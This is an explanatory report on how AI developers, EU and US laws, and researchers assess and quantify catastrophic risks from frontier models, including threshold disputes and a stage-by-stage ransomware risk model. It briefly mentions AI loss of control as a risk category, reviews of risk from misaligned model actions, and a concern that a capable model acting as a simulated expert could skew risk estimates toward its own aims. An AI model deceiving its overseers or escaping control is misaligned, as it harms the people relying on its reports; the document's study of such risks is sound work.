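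This report raised the overall rating from "very low" to "low". According to a news story carried by Webull, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the more cautious rating because it had become less certain after its models behaved unexpectedly in cybersecurity tests. So the higher rating partly reflects lower confidence rather than a higher likelihood. A range could have shown this directly. For example, a change from "0.1% to 0.5%" to "0.1% to 3%" would show that the worst case had become more plausible while the best case had not changed.

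The verdict on biological risk depends heavily on safeguards, and the August report revealed that some had not been working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on some conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, on platforms where some 50,000 vetted contractors gave feedback on the models. The Russian article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) adds that the February report had not covered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic later searched the conversations with another model, which flagged 1,197 of them, and found no clear malicious use.

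That is reassuring about the contractors, but no capability test could have detected this kind of failure. Anthropic said that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. A numerical estimate made in February would also have missed the failure, unless the assessors had allowed for safeguards failing in unforeseen ways.

### What companies promise to estimate

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined whether companies commit to setting acceptable levels of probability and severity of harm before they test a model. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, Cohere had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%.

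One group of criteria covered the largest risk a company will accept. Stelling and colleagues think companies should express this risk as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on these criteria, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues would have given credit for clear conditions in words, so the low scores don't just reflect a lack of numbers.

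Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere in the industry on every criterion. It would get 75% for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas. They suggest that companies can copy governance from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be invented.

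The study scores what companies have promised in writing, not what they do, so it would miss a company that estimates probabilities privately without promising to. Someone who doubts that quantitative risk modelling is possible would also object to the criteria, which mark companies down for not doing it. Malcolm Murray, the study's second author, led the work on such modelling described earlier in this report.

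Several frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors have already released, which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) praises Anthropic's August report for estimating both the total risk from the company's models and the risk they add to what others have released. He finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the main dangers the report considers.

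### Did companies move their thresholds?

In 2026, critics accused companies of moving thresholds as their models approached them. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons. According to the Russian article, the threshold once covered models that significantly help attackers but now covers only those that functionally replace scarce human expertise. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company policies, notes that Anthropic called the new wording a clarification and applied its earlier arguments to it without repeating the analysis.

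The wording of the threshold changed between the February and August risk reports, and the change seems to be more than a "clarification". In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That sounds like an admission that the model had reached the threshold under the old wording, as the Russian article describes it, but not under the new wording, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. Anthropic didn't say whether the help extended to new weapons, so the case isn't conclusive.

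In Anthropic's defence, the older CB-1 threshold still covers significant help with known weapons, and the company tightened its biological safeguards for Mythos 5 even though it judged the model to be below CB-2. A company that only wanted to avoid the burden of reaching a threshold would have had no reason to tighten them.

Anthropic also updated its threshold for automated AI research during the same period, but still reached it. One way to reach the threshold is for AI to cause a "dramatic acceleration" of the company's progress, which Anthropic tests for by looking for a sustained doubling. In its assessment of Mythos 5.2, it estimated the acceleration at 1.88 times (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28) and concluded that the model was below the threshold. thezvi objected that nobody could be confident the model was below it when 32 of 100 reruns of the calculation gave a figure of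 2 or more. The day after the model's release, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models.

OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the highest cyber threshold and released it with restrictions, which also counts against the broader accusation. The fairest conclusion is that Anthropic changed at least one threshold in a way that helped a model stay below it, but that this was not a general rule.

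Stelling and colleagues found other commitments that seem to have weakened without a clear explanation. They argue that stating an acceptable level of risk explicitly makes such changes visible. Anyone can see that a company has raised its limit from 1% to 5%, but it is much harder to tell whether replacing an expert is a higher bar than significantly helping an attacker.

### Why developers rely on judgement

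Anthropic does not derive its verdict on biological risk from test scores, mainly because the tests cover too little. They are short, and their designers choose tasks that bring out particular abilities. They may miss the risk from a model that makes all biological research more productive. They may also exaggerate what a model can do in a real laboratory, where even experienced scientists struggle to get the best out of it. The company therefore considers automated tests necessary but not sufficient, and gives weight to what experts notice when they work with the model.

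Tests also become less useful as models improve. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's tests of AI research, so the company no longer bases its verdicts on those tests and did not run them on Mythos 5.1. It now relies more on its staff's experience of working with the model. The Frontier Model Forum defends flexibility in the choice of method, arguing that any method may be valid if it rigorously connects the evidence to a conclusion about safety.

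These are good reasons not to treat a test score as a measure of risk, but they are weaker reasons for stating the final verdict only in words. An expert who has considered everything the tests miss could still give a rough number for what she means by "low".

Critics complain more about not knowing what would have changed the verdict than about the missing numbers. thezvi writes that decisions about thresholds are still "a function of vibes", because the scores go up with each model and Anthropic then decides whether they have gone up enough. He thinks most of these decisions have been right, including the one on biological weapons. But he wants the company to say in advance what result would lead to a different decision, and he doubts that its present methods would catch a sudden jump in ability. A company could name such a result without estimating a probability, for example by giving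 the expert rating that would put a model over the threshold.

In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research to be "very low". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's reasoning in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Like a WTO panel, METR examined whether the argument justified the conclusion, and it did not need a number to do so. By August, Anthropic rated the same risk "low" and said it was less confident than before.

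In a separate review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But it found several of the supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record can rule out frequent disasters but not rare ones. If major incidents happened once every two weeks on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in six weeks. A company deciding whether to release a new model doesn't yet have a record of public use to rely on.

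## What do AI laws and codes require an assessment to contain?

Laws in the EU, California and New York require developers of the most capable AI models to assess the risk of severe harm. None requires them to quantify it. The EU comes closest, because its code of practice calls for estimates of probability and severity, though it lets developers express either in words. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish summaries of their assessments but don't specify what an assessment must estimate.

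| | Status in December 2026 | Probability | Severity | Are words enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Part of the definition of risk | Part of the definition of risk | The Act prescribes no form |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way of complying with the Act | Required | Required | Yes |
| SB 53 | Law | No express requirement | Only as a cut-off | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No express requirement | Only as a cut-off | Yes |

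### The EU's definition of risk

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the AI Act's definitions, describes risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The definition doesn't require either part to be a number, or the two to be multiplied. It resembles the pest definition in the SPS Agreement, which requires an assessor to evaluate likelihood. In the salmon dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the assessor could do so in words.

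The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which is a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models and that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition contains no figure for deaths or damage. Recital 114 of the EU AI Act, which explains the duties, says that developers should test these models before first releasing them and should continuously assess and mitigate the risks, so a set of benchmark scores would not be enough.

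*Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a research project on the Act, points to a tension in this approach between the word "risk", which implies quantification, and the Act's coverage of risks to fundamental rights, which brings in a qualitative perspective. An assessor can count the people whom a biased system wrongly refuses a loan, but would struggle to put a price on a loss of free expression. This is a good reason not to demand numbers for every risk under the Act, but a weaker reason to accept a purely qualitative assessment of cyberattacks, whose damage people already measure in money.

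### What the code asks developers to estimate

The Commission published the code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

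The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a developer to look for risks and always consider four: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios and gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, for example from past incidents or interviews with experts. It tests the model, and then it models the risk, which in the code means specifying the pathways to harm. This step can be purely descriptive. The requirement to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" comes only in the next step, Measure 3.4.

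AI Frontiers' summary used the verb "quantifies", but the code uses "estimate" and allows estimates to be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. They can be expressed as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format.

| Format | The code's example | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "moderate" or "critical" | One overall rating |
| Qualitative matrix | "probability: unlikely" × "impact: high" | Probability and severity, in words |
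| Quantitative matrix | "X-Y%" × "X-Y EUR damage" | Probability and severity, as ranges |

The first example is a poor illustration of the duty. A rating of "critical" could describe a likely accident of moderate size or an unlikely disaster, so the rating alone conveys neither probability nor severity. The developer has to justify its estimates to the EU's AI Office and could state probability and severity separately in that justification, but the code doesn't clearly require this. The code also gives no example of a semi-quantitative estimate. Words tied to numerical ranges, like those in Australia's apple study, would presumably qualify.

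Even the quantitative example can leave the size of the risk unclear. If a developer filled it in with a probability of 1–5% and damage of €1 billion to €10 billion, the expected damage could be anywhere from €10 million to €500 million. The example also doesn't include a time period, so the 1–5% might refer to one year or to the model's whole time on the market.

### A measurable limit and an unmeasured risk

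Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's code covers how a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four main risks, the developer must define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer may add risk estimates to the definitions, but doesn't have to.

The code is therefore stricter about the form of the limit than about the form of the estimate. A developer could set its limit at a score of 60% on a hacking test, describe the risk as "moderate", and satisfy the requirements on form. But it also has to justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, which means explaining why a model that scores 59% is safe enough to release. That would be hard without at least a rough idea of how often attackers would succeed with such a model and how much damage they would do.

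The developer must also leave a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that people get around. This is simple on a test scale, since a developer with a limit of 60% could treat a model that scores 50% as having reached it. On a verbal scale, "low" is presumably below "moderate", but the gap can't be measured, so nobody can tell whether it is large enough.

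The code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties that the margin should reflect. Checking that accuracy requires past estimates that events could have proved wrong. If a company rated ten models "low" and one of them contributed to a serious attack, whether the ratings were accurate would depend on what the company meant by "low".

The code requires a dated forecast of capability, but not of harm. For each risk with tiers, the developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. A company could therefore tell the AI Office that it expects to reach its next cyber tier between March and September, but describe the resulting danger only in words, such as "critical".

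### The reasoning behind the word

The code partly makes up for this by requiring a detailed explanation. Before release, the developer must send the AI Office a report giving its risk estimates, the reasons for them, and the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. The report must compare the risk with safeguards to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. It must also include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can form their own view.

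The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold, and must update the report if one of them occurs. Requiring this description partly addresses thezvi's complaint that Anthropic doesn't say in advance what would change its verdict.

These duties resemble the standard that the Appellate Body applied to Australia's apple study, where assessors could use their judgement but had to show how they got from the evidence to the conclusion. A developer that sets out its scenarios, evidence and doubts before rating a risk "moderate" gives officials much to examine. The public may see much less, because developers need to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they may remove sensitive material.

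### What can "state of the art" mean when nobody agrees on a method?

The code requires methods that are at least "state of the art" for modelling and estimating risk. Jackson and colleagues object that the code doesn't specify these methods and that specialists haven't reached a consensus. The code's glossary defines "state of the art" only in general terms, as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

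The code's call for something better than best practice still has some effect, because the glossary defines best practice as whatever developers accept as the best approach at the time. A developer therefore can't defend its method just by showing that its competitors use it. If every company settled its ratings in a staff discussion, that might count as best practice, but the code would still call for a better method. The code's introductory text makes an exception where a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

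It is less clear where the forefront lies. Engineers who assess nuclear plants calculate the probability of an accident by breaking it down into smaller failures. Ziosi and colleagues find that emerging practice in AI often departs from established risk management and may undermine it, so a regulator could argue that AI companies should catch up with older industries. But Jackson and colleagues warn that the nuclear methods assume engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail. That assumption is much more realistic for a reactor than for an AI model that people use for almost anything.

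Jackson and colleagues describe a method designed for AI, proposed by Wisakanto and colleagues, that traces pathways from an AI system's features to harm in society, places the risk in bands and records the assumptions. They also compare two proposals that are more fully quantitative. If an official asked a developer why it uses none of these methods, the developer could reply that nobody has shown that they give accurate results for models like its own. But it would need to have considered the question, because the code requires it to keep a justification for any method it relies on as state of the art and to provide that justification on request.

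The requirement can also rule out going straight from a test score to a rating of "low", because a company that doesn't describe how an attack would unfold has not modelled the risk. The standard should rise over time, since developers must review their frameworks at least every 12 months and keep them state of the art. The experts who led the drafting urged the AI Office to issue ongoing guidance on compliance, which could eventually establish that developers are expected to use a method that is now disputed.

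The measure that contains the phrase "state of the art" expressly allows qualitative estimates, so the phrase is hard to read as an implicit duty to quantify. It more naturally means that a company may give its final estimate in words but must use the best available method to reach it.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's law uses specific amounts of harm to define a "catastrophic risk", but the definition does not itself require a calculation. *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, defines the term as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's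 control, or commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

These figures determine which harms the law covers. They don't require a developer to work out how likely such an incident is, and they set no limit on that likelihood. In the following invented cases, a model carries out cyberattacks on its own.

| Danger | Expected damage in a year | Could it be a "catastrophic risk"? |
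|---|---|---|
| A 1% yearly chance of an attack costing $1.2 billion | $12 million | Yes |
| A 20% yearly chance of an attack costing $1.2 billion | $240 million | Yes |
| 30 attacks a year costing $100 million each | $3 billion | No |

The first two dangers fall into the same category, although one is 20 times as likely as the other. The third does by far the most damage in total, but no single attack causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law also uses only a threshold for severity. A developer has to consider whether an incident could harm more than 50 people, but not whether it would harm 60 or 6 million.

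SB 53 addresses likelihood only through the words "foreseeable" and "material". A developer could decide that the 1% chance in the first row is too small to be material, but the law sets no threshold for "material". The workplace regulator OSHA, by contrast, eventually put a number on "significant".

The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. A system card like Anthropic's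 can serve as the public report, and "low, but still not negligible" appears to be an acceptable result.

New York's requirements are almost the same. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the two figures, and lets developers set their own thresholds. Unlike California's law, it requires them to describe their methods "in detail". According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

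Wiley also notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to add reporting requirements. The office might use this power to set a common format for risk estimates. The Act already lets it prescribe the form of a separate statement of a developer's ownership and contact details, but New York has not yet provided for as much uniformity in how developers describe catastrophic risk.

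Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The rule should discourage deception, but it may also make companies reluctant to publish numerical estimates. A prosecutor can compare a published estimate of 0.1% with the company's internal documents, whereas "low" is compatible with almost anything in them. The good-faith exception should protect an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong, but a cautious lawyer might still advise the company to write "low" instead of a number.

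### Voluntary promises and unfinished bills in Washington

The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six of the largest AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

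The December deadlines concern who checks a company's work, not how the company expresses risk. The January standards could address how companies express risk, or they could cover only procedures, such as who must approve a release. Without a common format, an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own method, but will find it harder to tell whether the company's "low" risk means the same as a competitor's.

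Members of Congress have proposed three stricter measures, none of which was law in early December 2026. The news site Transformer reports that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

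A regulator's power to block models leaves open what form a risk assessment must take. The regulator could block any model that reached a capability threshold, without estimating the risk. But a company that lost months of revenue would want to know why, and the regulator might then have to show how large the danger was, as OSHA had to do for benzene. If models needed approval before release, the company would presumably have to make the case for releasing them, and an assessment in words alone might not be enough.

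### Flexibility and comparison

Legislators have sensible reasons for leaving the form of an assessment open. Researchers are still testing the available methods, and if a law prescribed one, companies might go on using it after a better one appeared. A law that required numbers would also make developers produce figures for dangers they barely understand, and officials might trust those figures too much. Under the European Commission's code, developers who achieve equal or better safety by more efficient means should get credit for it. Officials also have only a handful of companies to supervise, so they can read each report closely and ask questions.

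Results are hard to compare when developers describe risk in different ways. Jackson and colleagues write that without standard methods, regulators are left with qualitative descriptions and competing approaches. If three developers each used a different one of the code's example formats, the AI Office would receive a single word from one, a pair of words from another and two ranges from the third, and it could not tell which model was the most dangerous. California's legislature recognised the problem when it declared that "standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. The law it passed standardises the topics of the reports, but each developer still chooses its own thresholds and way of describing risk.

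A regulator could make the answers more comparable without prescribing a method by asking every developer the same question. The hardest part of drafting that question is describing an event specific enough to have a probability, and the definition used by California and New York already does this. A regulator could ask for the chance that a model will contribute to such an incident within a year of its release, and accept either a range or a word from a common scale. It would also need to supply shared assumptions, such as how many groups are planning attacks, because otherwise two companies could give very different estimates for identical models.

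## How is a capability result turned into a risk estimate?

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, have developed a method for turning test scores into estimates of yearly damage and have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The method requires them to state the kind of assumptions a regulator would need, such as how many groups attempt a certain attack. Many of these assumptions are guesses, but for one of the nine attacks the researchers have published each guess for the case without AI and the reason for it, so a critic can change a guess and recalculate the total.

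### The six steps

Murray and colleagues divide the method into six steps:

1. Choose a small set of scenarios to represent a type of danger.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone could estimate: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each stage of the attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
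4. Choose tests whose results could indicate how much AI changes each factor.
5. Ask experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model that reached a given level on the tests.
6. Combine the answers in a computer simulation.

The first step is to choose which attacks to model. Common classifications of attackers, targets and methods in cybersecurity allow about 560 combinations. The researchers modelled nine, ranging from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. They favoured attacks that were already common and left out those where they expected AI to make little difference. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but the results can't show how AI affects cyberattacks in general.

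For the second step, the researchers used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or spreading through it. They generally kept a tactic as a stage only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. When every stage is necessary, the chance of success is the product of the stages' chances. When attackers can try several methods and need only one to work, the chance of success is one minus the chance that all of them fail. For example, two independent methods that each work half the time give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

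For the fourth step, they examined about two dozen benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 competition-style hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers avoided multiple-choice tests because these bear little resemblance to an attack. They also avoided tests marked by another AI model, because changing that model would make old scores useless. An uplift trial would resemble a real attack more closely, but it is expensive and its results soon go out of date.

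In the fifth step, experts imagine an AI model that reliably solves tasks up to a certain difficulty and usually fails at anything harder. They estimate each factor for attackers who have that model, and repeat this for about five levels of difficulty. The answers form a rough curve for each factor, relating it to test performance. When a new model comes out, the researchers can read its estimates off the curves without asking the experts again.

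The simulation computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and calculates the damage. It repeats this many thousands of times to produce a spread of possible totals. The average of these totals is usually higher than the total calculated from best guesses alone, because experts' ranges tend to stretch further above their best guesses than below them. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers take the average to be (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If an expert's three values were 1, 10 and 49 groups, the average would be 15, compared with her best guess of 10.

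### A ransomware attack, stage by stage

The published example is a ransomware attack on companies with 75 to 250 employees. A group of about ten criminals gets in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the following chances of success for criminals without useful help from AI.

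| Stage | Most likely value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Find the important systems and data | 85% | 70% to 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| Gather the data | 90% | 75% to 95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70% to 90% |
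| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60% to 90% |

Each range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so the researchers thought there was a 10% chance that the true value lay outside it. Criminals are at least as likely to succeed as to fail at every stage, but the product of the nine values is 6.4%, or about one attempt in 16.

The researchers estimated that 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year and that a successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. Most of that is the cost of recovery, and the rest is the ransom, averaged over all victims because only about 30% pay. The expected damage without AI is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

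The figure of 10 groups comes from a chain of assumptions. The researchers started with about 700 gangs and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware rented from specialist suppliers, a number they based loosely on the size of LockBit, a well-known operation. They assumed that 200 of these were teams of about ten people, that 40% of the teams attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves about nine, which they rounded to 10. They thought the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40. Varying the number of groups across that range, with everything else unchanged, would move the total from about $10 million to about $410 million.

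The researchers had three figures for the number of attacks attempted each year. They calculated that ten people could manage about 150, that past successes implied 350, and that a gang might need 400 to get paid often enough to stay together. They settled on 200. But the figure of 350 assumes that 10% of attempts succeed. With the scenario's own success rate of 6.4%, the same calculation gives nearly 550, which is above the researchers' range of 75 to 500.

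### Adding AI to the scenario

The published inputs for criminals with AI come from an AI model that answered as five different cybersecurity specialists ("simulated experts"). One set of inputs represents the best AI of October 2025, when the leading scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The other represents AI that can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. Multiplying the most likely values gives these totals.

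| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group in a year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Cost of a successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |
| Expected damage in a year | $102 million | About $260 million | About $600 million |

The simulation's most likely values aren't comparable with figures calculated as simple products. The simulation's most likely total for the best AI of 2025 is $103 million, the peak of a lopsided distribution, while the total without AI is a product, $102 million. Comparing the two would make AI appear to add almost nothing. The same mismatch would make AI appear to lower the chance of success, from 6.4% (a product) to 1.6% (the simulation's most likely value). The table avoids this by using products in every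 column, but it is still crude. The researchers warn that combining experts' most likely values by multiplying them is statistically unsound.

The simulated range is more informative than its peak. For the best AI of 2025, it runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, a factor of about 200. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, a common shape for products of uncertain quantities, its mean is about $450 million. For AI that solves every task, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. These ranges describe uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not chance variation from year to year.

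In the table, the higher chance of success accounts for more than half of the proportional increase from the first column to the second. In the third column, the growth in the number of groups becomes more important. Across all nine scenarios, no single factor was consistently the main cause of the increase, though the number of attempts per attacker never was. The uncertainty is also spread across the factors, so the risk estimate would still have a wide range even if the exact number of groups were known.

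The calculation assumes that criminals can use all of the AI model's capabilities. A company deciding whether to release a model would also need to account for the chance that criminals get past its safeguards. If only a fifth of the groups got past them, the additional damage in the second column would fall from about $160 million to roughly $30 million.

The best AI of 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, but lowered it for espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than for attacks without AI, which removed some of the highest values and lowered the average. So part of the apparent reduction comes from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. AI has also improved since these estimates,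 and after GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, the third column may now be more accurate than the second.

### Nine experts and their simulated colleagues

Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for the ransomware scenario. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then revise them. In each round, every expert estimated ten factors at five levels of difficulty. For each of these 50 combinations, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

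In discussion, the experts gave reasons that a number alone would not convey. Some doubted that AI would attract many new gangs, because technical skill was not the main barrier to joining the business. LockBit, for example, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could manage without an established supplier by using old, freely available ransomware code. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI model that was good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

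An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has some reason to be less sure of it. The researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were just as confident when they disagreed with the group. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for a factor at every level of difficulty.

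The researchers used simulated experts because the nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as each of five specialists, such as a malware analyst, and had one human expert check for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the human estimates, sometimes by as much as 70%.

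Differences of this size compound when the factors are multiplied. If estimates of the number of groups, the attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be only 2.7% (0.3³) as large. The human experts did expect AI to increase the damage by far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than ten times as much. If the humans are right, the estimates in the table are much too low, and those for the other eight scenarios, which rely entirely on simulated experts, may be too.

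The simulated experts also sometimes judged an AI model less helpful when it could solve a harder task, which is illogical because the researchers had told them that it could solve all the easier tasks too. Jackson and colleagues have a more basic worry that using AI to estimate the danger from AI is circular, because a model's answers reflect its training and a more capable model might shape its answers to suit its own aims. They recommend combining simulated experts with human oversight, partly because officials may not accept a machine's forecast even if it is accurate.

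### From hacking puzzles to malware

An earlier pilot shows why experts can draw different conclusions from the same test result. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) studied one stage of an attack on a large company, in which criminals create and install malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The pilot's experts estimated how much this chance would rise if the criminals had an AI model that could solve a particular Cybench puzzle but nothing harder.

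The researchers chose five puzzles. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. The researchers invited twenty experts, of whom eleven accepted and seven completed the two-hour online workshop. They discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read about it and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise their answers.

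On average, the experts thought the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They thought a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range is wide largely because the two groups disagreed.

The two groups disagreed sharply about the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest team about four hours. After the discussion, the three remaining experts in the first group estimated the chance of success at 60%, 55% and 60%, while both remaining experts in the second group said 33%. The average is 48%, but no expert gave an estimate between 33% and 55%. Because the experts talked only to members of their own group, the discussion helped them agree with one another but widened the gap between the groups' averages from about 18 percentage points to 25.

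The first group reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI model that solved such difficult puzzles would help them considerably. The second group replied that a puzzle is a neat, isolated problem, whereas creating working malware involves many problems that affect one another. They also thought that few criminals would know how to get the best out of an AI model. Murray and colleagues treat the second group's figures as a cautious minimum. That seems fair, though the views of two experts are very little evidence for it.

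The dispute is useful because evidence could settle some of it. The groups disagreed about what solving a puzzle shows, so another hundred puzzles would not help, as the researchers recognise. An uplift trial in which people built harmless imitation malware would address the question directly. Several experts also asked how good the victim's defences were and how long the criminals had. Experts who assumed different answers were in effect estimating different events, and a more detailed scenario would have removed that source of disagreement with little effort.

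### When one stage depends on another

Multiplying the chances of success at successive stages gives the right answer only if each chance assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. Suppose an attack has three stages and criminals on average succeed at each one half the time (these figures are invented). If the stages were independent, the chance of completing all three would be 0.5³ = 12.5%.

But suppose half the groups are skilled and succeed at each stage 80% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and succeed 20% of the time. The average for each stage is still 50%, but the chance that a randomly chosen group completes all three is 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%. Assuming independence would underestimate the risk by about half. With nine such stages, the estimate would be about 34 times too low.

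A Bayesian network represents this kind of dependence in a diagram. Each circle stands for something uncertain, arrows show what it depends on, and a table gives its probability in each case. In the example, a circle for skill would have an arrow to each of the three stages. If a group gets through the first stage, the chance that it is skilled rises from 50% to 80%, which makes its chance at the second stage 68%. If it succeeds there too, its chance at the third is about 76%. Multiplying 50%, 68% and 76% gives the correct answer, 26%.

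SaferAI's researchers use a simple Bayesian network for their own calculations. They ask for the chance of success at each stage given that the attackers have completed the previous one, so multiplying the answers is correct in principle. But the correct answers in the example are 50%, 68% and 76%, and an expert could easily picture a typical group each time and answer 50% three times. The network also doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although an easier crime would probably attract more criminals.

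Assuming independence can also make a risk look too high. If two methods of breaking in each work half the time and fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one works is 75%. But if both work against companies that neglect their software updates and fail against all others, the second method never succeeds where the first has failed, and the chance stays at 50%.

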